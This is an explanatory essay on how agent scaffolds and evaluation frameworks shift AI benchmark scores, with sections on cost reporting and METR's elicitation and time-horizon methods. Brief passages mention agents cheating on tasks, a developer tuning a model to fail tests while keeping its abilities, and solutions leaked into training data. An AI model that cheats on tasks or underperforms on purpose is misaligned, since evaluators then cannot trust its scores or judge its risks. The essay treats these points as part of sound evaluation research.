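# Scaffolding and the comparison of AI models on agent benchmarks

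## What a scaffold is and how it changes an agent's score

An AI agent works through a task over many steps, running commands and using the results to choose its next move. It consists of a language model and a scaffold, the software that many authors call a harness. The model only turns text into text, so the scaffold has to pass it the task, carry out the commands it writes and end the run. Researchers compare agents on benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with an automatic check of the result. The usual score is the pass rate, the share of tasks that the agent completes.

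Pass rates are mostly published under a model's name, but a higher score may reflect a better scaffold rather than a better model. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own benchmarks, reports that changing only the scaffold shifted GPT-5's score on a popular coding benchmark by up to 11 percentage points, and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. The scores of rival models often differ by less than that.

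### One bug, step by step

Suppose a Python date library crashes on 29 February. The agent receives a user's bug report and a copy of the code, and it has to change the code so that the date works and nothing else breaks.

The scaffold first builds the prompt from general instructions, the bug report and a description of the available tools. It may add a map of the files, or leave the model to find the faulty function without one. The model replies with text that contains, for example, a command to search the code for "February", and the scaffold has to extract that command. Terminus 2, the reference scaffold for the Terminal-Bench benchmark, expects replies in JSON or XML, according to Harbor's *Terminus-2*. A missing bracket can prevent it from extracting any command. In the runs behind Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026), an independent leaderboard, the scaffold then repeats the query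 with a warning. Without that retry, a single formatting error could cause the whole task to fail.

Next the scaffold runs the command. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of scaffolds for software agents, allowed three minutes per command. If the date library's full test suite takes four minutes, the model never gets the result and has to run fewer tests. Scaffolds also differ in how much a model can do in one step. In the same study, mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold of roughly 100 lines, held models to about one tool call per step, while the strongest Qwen model made nearly two per step in OpenCode, a full product.

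The output then has to fit into the context window, the limited amount of text that a model can take in. A failing test suite may print thousands of lines. One scaffold that Hu and colleagues built saves oversized output to a file and shows the model a short preview. When fewer than 8,000 tokens (word fragments) of space remain, Terminus 2 has the model summarise the history, write questions about what the summary lacks and answer them. It then replaces the middle of the history with the result. If this removes the name of the faulty function, the model has to find it again.

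Commands also fail for reasons unrelated to the bug, such as a missing package. The scaffold may pass on the raw error, try again or return nothing useful. Until the fault shows up in the model's input, the model continues with wrong information. The run ends when the model reports that the bug is fixed or reaches a limit. Hu and colleagues stopped agents after 250 steps on bug-fixing tasks. Terminus 2 allows a million turns by default, so in practice the limit on its runs is time.

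Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, put this loop into symbols. At step *t* the run has a state *s*ₜ, which comprises the full context and any stored memory. The model does not receive *s*ₜ. It receives *c*(*s*ₜ), the part that the scaffold places in its context, and it draws its next action from a probability distribution that depends on that part alone:

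*a*ₜ ~ π( · | *c*(*s*ₜ))

Two scaffolds with different functions *c* therefore give the same model different inputs, and each difference in the model's actions changes the state for the next step. Over a task of a hundred steps, a small difference in trimming can compound.

### The scaffold and the evaluation framework

The evaluation framework prepares a sealed copy of the code, starts the agent, records what happens and, once the agent has stopped, runs the tests to check whether the date bug is gone. One framework can run many scaffolds. Inspect, made by the UK AI Security Institute, and Harbor, which runs Terminal-Bench, are both evaluation frameworks. The command that Terminal-Bench gives its users separately specifies the framework (Harbor), the benchmark version (4.1.0), the agent software (Claude Code), the model (Claude Sonnet 5) and the number of attempts per task (five).

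People use the word "harness" for both the scaffold and the evaluation framework that runs it. When Terminal-Bench launched in May 2025, its makers called their framework the "harness" and the scaffold inside it the "agent". So a statement that two models ran "in the same harness" may mean that they had the same prompts and tools, or only that the same program scored them. If they shared only the scoring program, differences between their scaffolds can still affect the comparison.

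### Three ways to read a score

Zhang and colleagues write B(M, H) for the benchmark score of model M in scaffold H. Suppose one developer publishes B(M₁, H₁) and a competitor publishes B(M₂, H₂). If someone has also run both models in a shared scaffold H₀, simple arithmetic splits the gap between the published scores:

B(M₁, H₁) − B(M₂, H₂) = [B(M₁, H₀) − B(M₂, H₀)] + [B(M₁, H₁) − B(M₁, H₀)] − [B(M₂, H₂) − B(M₂, H₀)]

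The first bracket compares the models in the shared scaffold. The other two measure how much each model gains or loses when it moves from the shared scaffold to its own. The two published scores alone are not enough to calculate any of these terms. The split also depends on the choice of H₀, because a scaffold can help one model more than another, which statisticians call an interaction.

According to Zhang and colleagues, people read the same score in three ways: as a fact about the model, as a measure of progress on the benchmark, and as a fact about the agent. They hold that only the last is well defined. That seems broadly right. A company that plans to deploy M₁ in H₁ can learn from B(M₁, H₁) how well that agent performs, at least on tasks like those in the benchmark. Calling M₁ the better model also requires that it stay ahead in other reasonable scaffolds. Rising record scores are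 similarly ambiguous, because a new scaffold around an old model can set a record.

### SWE-bench and the scaffolds of 2024

SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, showed this last possibility early. Its tasks are bug reports and requests from GitHub, a site that hosts open-source code. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent design, describes the version that became standard, SWE-bench Verified. It has 500 tasks from twelve Python projects, which people selected from the original 2,294 by removing tasks with vague descriptions or broken tests. The agent sees the report or request and the code, and its repair counts if it passes hidden tests.

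Three scaffolds from 2024 approached such tasks in different ways. *SWE-agent* (2024), by Princeton researchers, focused on the interface between the model and the computer. People use computers through tools designed for people, so SWE-agent gives the model its own commands for moving around the code, editing files and running tests. The model chooses which to use and in what order. With the date bug, it might search the code, edit it, run a test and go back if the test fails.

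*Agentless* (2024) did away with that freedom. The program takes the model through a fixed procedure:

1. The model names suspicious files, and a separate text search adds more.
2. The model narrows these down to particular classes, functions or lines.
3. It writes several candidate repairs.
4. It writes several tests that try to reproduce the bug, and the program picks one by running them.
5. The program runs this test and the project's existing tests on the candidates, and submits the best.

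The model never decides to run a command or to go back a step.

By contrast, *OpenHands* (2024) presented a platform of the same name that supplies a rich working environment. *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation of Agent Frameworks on Code-centric Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) describes how the platform logs every action and observation as a stream of events, includes ready-made tools for editing and code search, and lets a general agent pass subtasks to specialized agents, such as one for web browsing.

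According to figures that Guo and colleagues collected, GPT-4o completed 23.2% of SWE-bench Verified tasks in SWE-agent and 38.8% in Agentless. Agentless follows a fixed procedure, which may have kept a 2024 model from losing track of the task. It also generates several repairs and tests them before submitting one, so part of its lead may come from extra tries. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a later version of SWE-agent with more tools scored 49.0%, close to Agentless at 50.8%, and OpenHands scored 53.0%. An older SWE-agent entry for Claude 3.5 Sonnet shows 33.6%, but it is dated June 2024 and other entries use the model's October version, so the change in model may account for some of the difference.

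These numbers describe models that have long been overtaken, and the gap between scaffolds on this benchmark has since shrunk. Hu and colleagues found that OpenHands led mini-SWE-agent on the public leaderboard by 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and by 5.5 points with Claude 4 Sonnet. Guo and colleagues report scores of 77.6% and 76.8%, respectively, for the two scaffolds with Claude Opus 4.5, a difference of four tasks in 500. The same model scored 80.9% with Anthropic's own scaffold.

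The gap between scaffolds may be smaller with recent models because stronger models need less help. Hu and colleagues suggest instead that developers may have trained recent models on tasks like those in the benchmark. In their controlled experiments, the gap did not narrow in the same way on less familiar tasks. Scores near the top of any benchmark also leave less room for a gap.

SWE-bench Verified is now a poor way to compare leading models in any scaffold. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of 27.6% of the tasks, chosen from those that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500, had tests that reject working fixes. OpenAI also found that solutions had leaked into training data. Scores kept rising anyway, and CodingFleet's *AI Coding Progress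 Tracker*, a vendor's list, has Claude Fable 5 at 93.9% in June 2026. A model with that score fails only about 30 tasks, so it must pass dozens whose tests OpenAI considers faulty. It could pass some of these by recalling the published solutions.

### Terminal-Bench and its neutral scaffold

Much of the attention has moved to Terminal-Bench, a project led by Stanford University and the Laude Institute. Its tasks take place in a command-line terminal and range from building the Linux kernel to fitting peaks in a spectrum. Each row on its leaderboard lists one model paired with one agent program, which makes the scaffold's role unusually easy to see. Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench* also reports scores by pair, and notes that some agent programs set or adjust the model's reasoning effort in ways that an evaluator cannot correct.

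Terminal-Bench's *Terminus* (2025) introduces a scaffold of the same name for evaluating models and explains why products such as Claude Code and Codex CLI were poorly suited to that purpose. They often stopped to ask a user for approval. Claude Code worked only with Anthropic's models at the time, and OpenAI might have designed Codex CLI to suit its own. Some of these programs also ran inside the task's environment, where a broken network connection could disable the agent. Terminus runs outside that environment and gives the model a single tool, a terminal session to which it sends keystrokes. Terminus 2 keeps this design.

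"Neutral" here describes the makers' intention, and the scaffold can still help or hurt some models more than others. On version 2.1 of the benchmark, Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* reports a score for GPT-5.4 mini of 66.1% in Codex CLI and only 36.9% in Terminus 2. Gemini 3 Pro does better in Terminus 2, at 73.9%, than in Google's Gemini CLI, at 65.8%.

Scores from the same leaderboard can be used in the formula above. GPT-5.5 in Codex CLI (83.2%) leads Gemini 3 Pro in Gemini CLI (65.8%) by 17.4 points. When both models run in Terminus 2, the lead is 4.1 points. The other 13.3 points come from the scaffolds. Compared with its score in Terminus 2, GPT-5.5 scores 5.2 points higher in Codex CLI, and Gemini 3 Pro scores 8.1 points lower in Gemini CLI. Each score has a margin of error of two to three points, so the order of the two models in Terminus 2 is not certain.

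GPT-5.5, from April 2026, also has many scores on one benchmark. The table adds two figures from R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026) and three from Vals AI.

| Who ran GPT-5.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Scaffold | Pass rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | not stated | 88.0% | R&amp;D World |
| Terminal-Bench team | Codex CLI | 83.2% | Snorkel AI |
| Anthropic | mini-SWE-agent | about 81% | R&amp;D World |
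| Terminal-Bench team | Terminus 2 | 78.0% | Snorkel AI |
| Vals AI | Terminus 2 | 76.4% | Vals AI |
| Vals AI | Codex | 57.3% | Vals AI |
| Vals AI | Factory | 57.3% | Vals AI |

The two Terminus 2 runs agree closely, but the two Codex runs differ by 26 points, and Vals AI does not explain why. A different version of the program, another reasoning setting or a fault in the set-up could be responsible. Whatever the cause, the name of a scaffold does not fully describe it.

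Other models' scores also vary between scaffolds, as GPT-5.5's does. Guo and colleagues looked at the 20 models that appeared in at least three scaffolds on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and found a median range of 13.6 points between a model's best and worst scores. This figure is only a rough guide, because the scaffolds were not randomly assigned and developers had presumably tuned the ones they submitted. The model also matters a great deal. With the scaffold fixed as Terminus 2, the pass rate rose from 35.2% for GPT-5 to 54.0% for GPT-5.2 and 64.7% for GPT-5.3-Codex.

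Newer versions of the benchmark are harder. On version 4.1, the leading entry, Copilot Fusion, scores 71.2%, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 65.8%. But the newer results can be less informative about scaffolds. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* lists each model once, usually in its developer's own program, and has no Terminus 2 rows. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 64.8% there in Claude Code, and GPT-6 Astra scores 58.2% in Codex. Without a shared scaffold, readers can't tell how much of the 6.6-point difference is due to the models.

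## The case for shared scaffolds and reported costs

A fair comparison of two models changes only the model. When the scores come from different scaffolds, the scaffold changes too, and either change could explain the gap. Running both models in one scaffold removes this ambiguity. In the formula above, H₁ and H₂ both become H₀, so the last two brackets are zero and only the difference between the models in H₀ remains.

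When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, many reports mistakenly compared scores from different scaffolds. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, tests models on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, and scores them on how efficiently they play compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% in a standard scaffold, which gives every model the same minimal interface, and 99.9% in a scaffold that uses OpenAI's own features for managing long conversations. The mistaken reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, scored in the standard scaffold. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the outlet's own coverage made this mistake. The mixed comparison put Astra's lead at 92.1 points, while its lead in the standard scaffold is 54.9 points, which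 is still enormous.

### Minimal scaffolds for comparing models

In a newsletter essay, Epoch AI bases its case for shared scaffolds on the shifts of up to 11 and 15 points on SWE-bench Verified mentioned earlier. Epoch considers the scaffold the most important choice in setting up such a benchmark. Scores on simple question-and-answer tests are less sensitive to setup. When Epoch varied the prompt and the randomness setting for one model on a 198-question science test, scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a spread that chance could explain.

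The essay also warns that an evaluator who customises the scaffold for each model may end up tuning it to the benchmark. It therefore recommends a standard scaffold such as mini-SWE-agent for comparing models, and leading products such as Claude Code for testing what the best agents can do.

The SWE-bench team uses mini-SWE-agent for the same purpose. It runs all models in this scaffold for a separate "bash only" leaderboard, while the full leaderboard is open to any system. The model reasons, issues a command, reads the output and repeats, a pattern known as ReAct. The scaffold's only tool is bash, a standard command line, and it doesn't use the tool-calling interface, the structured format in which many models request tools. It has so few features that a designer could do little to fit it to one developer's models. But it lacks features that some models may have learned to rely on.

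*Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for autonomous agents, applies the same principle with a fuller set of tools. Its scaffold contains no prompt, retry rule or other code specific to any model, which anyone can check in the published source. Its makers avoid commercial products because those change between releases, making old scores impossible to reproduce. They also checked whether the scaffold favoured Claude models. Across 14 models, it rejected 3.3% of tool calls as malformed, and four models from other developers had fewer rejections than Claude Opus 4.6. This is decent evidence that the tool format doesn't specially suit Claude, but weaker evidence about the rest of the scaffold, such as how it manages a long history.

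Epoch AI now follows both of its own recommendations. Its *SWE-bench Verified* describes a simple loop that gives every model a command line, an editing tool in Anthropic's style and a patching tool in OpenAI's. Epoch also reports runs in Claude Code and Codex. In February 2026 it upgraded the loop, the environments and the token limits, and scores rose significantly. It re-evaluated key models and now leaves older results out of its default graph. A shared scaffold also needs a version number, because a new model in the upgraded loop would have an unfair advantage over an old one in the original.

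### What Inspect standardises

Evaluators can also share the software around the scaffold. The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect*, developed with Meridian Labs, builds each evaluation from a dataset of problems, a "solver" that produces the answers and a "scorer" that grades them. It supplies standard tools, sealed environments for running untrusted code, and limits on messages, tokens, time and cost. It records each run in a log that others can read. More than 200 ready-made evaluations use these parts, so two laboratories can run the same tasks and grade them in the same way.

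In Inspect, the scaffold goes in the solver, which can be a single call to the model or a complete agent. Inspect includes a general ReAct agent, but evaluators can replace it. Meridian Labs' *Inspect SWE* makes Claude Code and Codex CLI available as Inspect agents. Each product runs inside the sealed environment, and Inspect relays its calls to the model. According to Meridian Labs (2026), the package also covered Gemini CLI, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent by May 2026.

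Even the built-in agent has settings that affect the score. In one example from the documentation, an agent searching a computer for a hidden piece of text may submit three answers and exchange up to 30 messages. If another evaluator allowed only one answer, the pass rate would probably fall, although both evaluators could truthfully report using Inspect's ReAct agent. METR, which measures how long a task agents can complete, also runs its tests on Inspect, and the Institute uses it for elicitation work.

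### Retries and the demand to report cost

Using a shared scaffold isn't enough to tell whether an agent does well because it is good or because it spends more. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues at Princeton (2024) demonstrated the problem in *AI Agents That Matter*, using HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. They compared some very simple methods with three of the elaborate agents researchers were publishing at the time, which debugged their code, reflected on mistakes or searched through alternative solutions.

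"Retry" prompts the model for a solution and runs the example tests that come with the problem. If the code fails, it prompts the model again, for up to five attempts in total. "Warming" does the same but raises the model's temperature setting from 0 to 0.3 and then 0.5, which makes the output more random. Neither method analyses what went wrong. The table gives averages over five runs with GPT-4, along with the cost of attempting all 164 problems.

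| Method | What it does | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | Writes one solution | 89.6% | $1.93 |
| Retry | Tries again after a failed test | 92.0% | $2.51 |
| Warming | Retries with more randomness | 93.2% | $2.45 |
| LDB | Debugs the code as it runs | 93.3% | $6.36 |
| Reflexion | Reflects on failures before retrying | 87.8% | $3.90 |
| LATS | Searches alternative solutions | 88.0% | $134.50 |

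Warming achieves almost the same gain over GPT-4 alone as LDB does, for much less money. Without that comparison, a reader might credit LDB's debugging with its 3.7-point gain. LATS costs about 55 times as much as warming and scores lower. A fourth method, "escalation", starts with a cheap model and moves to a more expensive one only after a failed test. It scored 85.0% for 27 cents, while LDB with the cheaper GPT-3.5 scored 80.2% for 63 cents.

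HumanEval is an easy case for retrying, because the program can stop once its code passes the example tests and GPT-4 alone already solved nine problems in ten. Kapoor and colleagues accept that debugging and reflection may help more on harder tasks such as SWE-bench. They argue for reporting cost either way, because if extra attempts can raise accuracy, a leaderboard that ignores cost rewards whoever buys the most attempts. They cite AlphaCode, an earlier programming system, whose accuracy rose from near zero to over 15% with 1,000 attempts and over 30% with a million.

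They propose plotting accuracy against cost and looking for the Pareto frontier, the set of agents that no other agent beats on both. More recent evidence suggests that this is still useful. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found that switching scaffolds changed the number of tokens used per solved task by a factor of up to 40, while the same model's pass rate changed by no more than 8 points.

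Which cost to report depends on the reader. A researcher may want to know whether a new training method produces a better model. Prices are a poor guide to that because they change over time and large companies can offer lower ones. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that researchers control for the computing power used in training instead. A company choosing an agent for a product cares about what it would pay at today's prices for its own pattern of use.

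NovelQA, a benchmark of questions about novels, illustrates the difference. The model receives a whole novel and all the questions about it at once, so the cost of reading the book is spread over many answers. Real users tend to ask one question at a time. For them, retrieving only the relevant passages was about as accurate as rereading the book for each question and cost less than a twentieth as much. On the benchmark, retrieval appeared to cost half as much. A company that used the benchmark's costs would therefore greatly underestimate the savings from retrieval.

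Kapoor and colleagues also ask evaluators to publish token counts alongside dollar costs, so that readers can recalculate the cost when prices change. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports both, with every model run in mini-SWE-agent. In September 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored 97.0% at $1.29 per task and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 96.4% at $0.10. The difference in accuracy is three tasks out of 500, which means very little on a benchmark with so many faulty tests. Opus 5 cost about thirteen times as much but used only 1.4 times as many tokens, so most of the difference in cost comes from the price per token, which could change at any time.

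ARC Prize now includes cost in its testing policy. It calculates cost from public retail prices rather than a developer's internal costs, and publishes costs and running times with its results on public tasks. The policy caps spending at $10,000 per run, although all the published Astra runs cost more than that. For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize reports results from the standard scaffold separately from those with the developer's features, and labels each result. Reporting costs as well as scores shows that the standard scaffold made Astra more expensive as well as less successful. Astra scored 62.7% at a cost of $26,098 with the standard scaffold, and 99.9% at a cost of $18,817 with the developer's features.

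### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

The Princeton team then tried to put these recommendations into practice on a large scale. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) reports 21,730 runs of agents built on 9 models, across 9 benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The runs cost about $40,000. Earlier results were of little use for comparing these models, because researchers had run four or more of the models in the same scaffold on only two of the nine benchmarks.

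The leaderboard, HAL, has its own evaluation framework, the HAL harness. To run in it, a scaffold needs only a small Python function that accepts a task and returns an answer. The framework starts the runs on hundreds of virtual machines, records every model call and tracks the cost. Researchers can then change the model while keeping the scaffold and benchmark fixed, or change the scaffold and keep the model.

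Higher spending often did not improve results. The most expensive model reached the Pareto frontier on only one of the nine benchmarks. Raising a model's reasoning effort left its accuracy the same or lower in 21 of 36 comparisons.

The HAL team also tested whether one scaffold could serve for different kinds of task. They built a "generalist" scaffold with general tools and prompts, and compared it with scaffolds designed for particular benchmarks. The specialised scaffold won 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, which asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers, and 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified. The generalist was cheaper in 20 of the 24 comparisons. These results count against using one scaffold for every benchmark, but not against choosing a good scaffold for each benchmark and running all models in it, as the team mostly did.

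A shared scaffold is harder to justify on Online Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark. HAL ran it with two scaffolds, Browser-Use, which automates a browser, and SeeAct, which works from screenshots. Claude models did better with Browser-Use and OpenAI models with SeeAct. Because of this interaction, which is of the kind described above, choosing either scaffold as the shared one would help one developer's models. The best agents from the two families were close in accuracy but far apart in cost. GPT-5 in SeeAct scored 42.3% for $171, and Claude Sonnet 4 in Browser-Use scored 40.0% for $1,577. Gundlach and colleagues have since reanalysed the HAL data.

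Shared software also makes errors easier to find because every run produces the same kind of log. While reading logs with the help of a language model, the team found that one customer-service scaffold included actual benchmark problems among its worked examples, so they discarded that scaffold's results. On three benchmarks, agents ran into an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file in roughly 40% of failed tasks. Some of those failures may have had little to do with the model, even though every model worked under the same rules.

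### CORE-Bench and the bias of a fixed scaffold

The main objection to a shared scaffold is that it always suits some models better than others. Epoch ran into this problem in 2025 when it ran SWE-bench Verified with tools from SWE-agent. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, report that some models often failed to call those tools correctly, which ended the attempt. DeepSeek R1-0528 scored 33% in Epoch's set-up, while its developer reported 57.6% with Agentless. Agentless needs no tool calls, but it also tries several repairs, so trouble with tools may explain only part of the gap.

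In a more striking case from late 2025, HAL tested Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench Hard in CORE-Agent, the benchmark's specialised scaffold, and published a score of 42%. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then told the team that the model did far better in Claude Code. The team checked the result, and Sayash Kapoor described it that December in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. The table combines his account with costs from HAL's *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard, and all its scores come from the original automatic grading.

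| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42.2% ($169) | 77.8% ($87) |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51.1% ($412) | 42.2% ($332) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44.4% ($92) | 62.2% ($68) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33.3% ($100) | 46.7% ($66) |

With the same model and grading, Opus 4.5 scored 35.6 points higher in Claude Code than in CORE-Agent, a gain of 16 of the benchmark's 45 tasks, at about half the cost. Opus 4.1's score fell. As a result, the older Opus model ranks above the newer one in CORE-Agent but below it in Claude Code. HAL ran each of these agents once, so Opus 4.1's four-task lead in CORE-Agent could easily be chance. Opus 4.5's 16-task lead in Claude Code is much harder to explain by chance. The comparison is less controlled for the two Sonnet models because their CORE-Agent scores come from runs with high reasoning effort.

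Correcting the grading raised the score again. Carlini had also found that the automatic grading wrongly rejected some answers over tiny rounding differences and others because the question allowed more than one valid reading. The team checked Opus 4.5's answers by hand, accepted its responses on eight affected tasks and removed a ninth task that had become impossible because its dataset was no longer online. This raised the score in Claude Code from 77.8% to 95.5%, with two failures left. The 17.7-point gain came entirely from the grading corrections. The CORE-Agent run has no corrected score, so subtracting its 42.2% from 95.5% would combine the effects of the grading and the scaffold and overstate what Claude Code contributed.

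Kapoor offers two possible explanations for the scaffold's effect. Anthropic may have tuned its 4.5 models to work well in Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which helped weaker models, may have hindered a stronger one. This matters for the objection because a shared scaffold with fewer instructions might be fair if the instructions caused the effect, but any scaffold from outside Anthropic would underrate these models if the tuning did.

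The other scores don't settle the question. Sonnet 4 also did better in Claude Code, although it predates the 4.5 models, so tuning specific to that series can't be the full explanation. HAL's page for *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* gives the model only 33.3% in the generalist scaffold, which lacks CORE-Agent's special instructions. That counts somewhat against the second explanation. But the team built both scaffolds on the same software library, and a weakness in that library could have lowered the model's score in each.

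Kapoor concluded that HAL's founding assumption, that models and scaffolds are only loosely coupled, might no longer hold. He said the team was considering scaffolds suited to specific models, and called on AI companies to disclose the scaffolds behind their published scores. Adding Claude Code to the leaderboard did not restore a fair comparison between developers, because HAL ran it only with Anthropic's models. Opus 4.5 scored 77.8% with Claude Code but only 42.2% with CORE-Agent, while Gemini 3 Pro's best score was 40.0%. The Princeton University team has since paused adding new models to HAL and now concentrates on measuring how reliable agents are.

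ARC Prize faced a similar objection and kept its shared scaffold. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) complained that the standard scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. As a result, GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out each game afresh with every move. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old messages instead of deleting them, as it does in its own products, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% with a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize later found an even larger effect when it tested Astra.

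ARC Prize still defends the standard scaffold, arguing that it gives developers a consistent comparison and that a truly general AI should cope with it. It treats results obtained with developers' own features as a separate measure of how well a model performs with the support its developer designed for it.

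## The case for fitting the scaffold to each model

Before releasing a model, a developer may want to know whether it could help someone break into computer networks, or do AI research with little human help. A low score on a test of these abilities is reassuring only if the model had a fair chance to succeed. If it failed because the scaffold cut off half of the instructions, anyone who later repairs the scaffold will have a more dangerous agent than the test suggested. METR, a nonprofit that tests models for such risks, therefore tries to measure what a model could do after plausible further work on prompts, tools, scaffolds or training, which evaluators call elicitation.

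In the notation above, a shared scaffold gives B(M, H₀). A risk assessment needs an estimate of

C(M) = max B(M, H),

where the maximum covers every scaffold H that someone could build with plausible effort. C(M) cannot be lower than B(M, H₀), as long as H₀ is one of those scaffolds, and it may be much higher.

Underestimating a model can have practical consequences. According to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a report on the models' tests and safeguards, OpenAI treats the GPT-5.6 models as highly capable in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, but not in AI self-improvement. If a poor scaffold lowers a model's scores, its developer may place it below a threshold that it has reached.

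### METR's guidelines, step by step

In March 2024 METR published example guidelines for elicitation and gave three reasons for doing it. First, thieves or employees could modify a model to make it more capable. Second, users of a popular model will try far more prompts and tools than any evaluator can. Third, a developer might have adjusted a model to fail the particular tests while keeping its underlying abilities, which is harder to do if the evaluator tries to make the model succeed.

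The procedure needs a development set of tasks, on which evaluators may experiment, and a separate test set.

1. The evaluators make sure that the model can follow instructions and use tools, with extra training if necessary. They give it the best scaffold available, which must at least let it reason in text, use a command line and handle tasks too long for its context window.
2. They run the development set, look for the main causes of failure and try to remove them. They repeat this until no easily fixable failures remain and they have dealt with every major type of failure. They may also stop after fixing the top five causes if new types keep appearing.
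3. They run the test set, read the failed runs and sort the failures into the types in the table below.
4. They check for signs of error or overfitting, and write a report. In it they declare that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically.

| Type of failure | Example | Treatment on the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious: easy to fix, with a fix that works on nearly all tasks | The scaffold cuts off the task instructions | Fix it and run again, or count the run as a success |
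| Real: no obvious fix | The model misunderstands a difficult technical concept | Leave it as a failure |
| Tradeoff: easy to fix for one kind of task, but the fix may do harm on others | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Treat it as spurious, or try to fix it on the development set and leave what remains |

The date bug described earlier involved this kind of tradeoff. A longer summary would help when the scaffold's summary omits the name of the faulty function, but it might fill the context window on other tasks.

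Sorting the failures takes judgement. METR suggests calling a model's habit spurious only if it recurs and mostly errs in the same direction, and if an attentive person without special expertise could spot and correct it. Refusing a task on ethical grounds counts as spurious, because a little training would probably remove the refusal. METR says the approach overstates a model's ability if evaluators wrongly treat failures as spurious. When it published the guidelines, METR had not yet carried out a full evaluation this way or confirmed by experiment that the three types behave as described.

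The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has since written a checklist for the same kind of work, *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. It calls for a suitable baseline, a pilot study and precautions against test data leaking into development. Researchers must also report failed attempts, so that colleagues don't repeat them. AISI varies the amount of elicitation to represent different attackers, since a skilled group with plenty of computing power can do more with a model than an amateur can. AISI describes current elicitation methods as inconsistent and hard to transfer between models and tasks. If a prompt or scaffold that helps one model often fails to help another, testing every model with the same scaffold will underestimate some models more than others.

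### How METR chooses a scaffold and measures a time horizon

METR's best-known results are time horizons. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, defined the 50% time horizon as the time people typically take for tasks that a model can complete with 50% success. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then fits a curve to each agent's results. With *t* for the human time and *p*(*t*) for the agent's predicted chance of success, the curve has the form

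*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *h* is the 50% time horizon, because *p* equals one half when *t* = *h*, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is *h* × 4^(−1/β). A scaffold that helps only on the hardest tasks can flatten the curve and so lower the 80% horizon, even though the agent does no worse on any task.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a shorter version of the 2024 procedure. Staff try the new model on a small development set, choose a scaffold such as ReAct, Triframe, Claude Code or Codex, and make changes to remove spurious failures. They then run the agent six times on each task in a larger test set, about a thousand runs in all, and check for cheating and for runs that had too few tokens. The process usually takes at least one or two weeks.

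METR doesn't fit a new scaffold to every model. It used one set-up for all six of the DeepSeek and Qwen models it tested in 2025, and found that DeepSeek's models were about as capable as the best models of late 2024. If the set-up suited DeepSeek's models badly, they were more capable than METR found. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) reported results from its ReAct scaffold, although OpenAI had supplied a guide to setting up Codex. The estimate also depended heavily on how METR scored cheating.

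Time horizon estimates are too imprecise to reveal a small scaffold effect. One of the measure's creators at METR puts the usual error at about a factor of two in each direction. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The trend over several years is more reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated it to account for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. However, a systematic error in those human times could change individual horizons by a factor of 2.3.

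Equal ratios between time horizons also don't mean equal progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that, on METR's tasks, going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks.

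### How much elicitation gains

In 2023 Epoch AI proposed measuring techniques that improve a model after its main training by their compute-equivalent gain. This is how many times as much training compute a developer would need to get the same improvement without the technique. AISI cites research that found gains of five to twenty times. Those figures are now mainly of historical interest, because developers have since built many of the techniques, such as step-by-step reasoning and tool use, into training.

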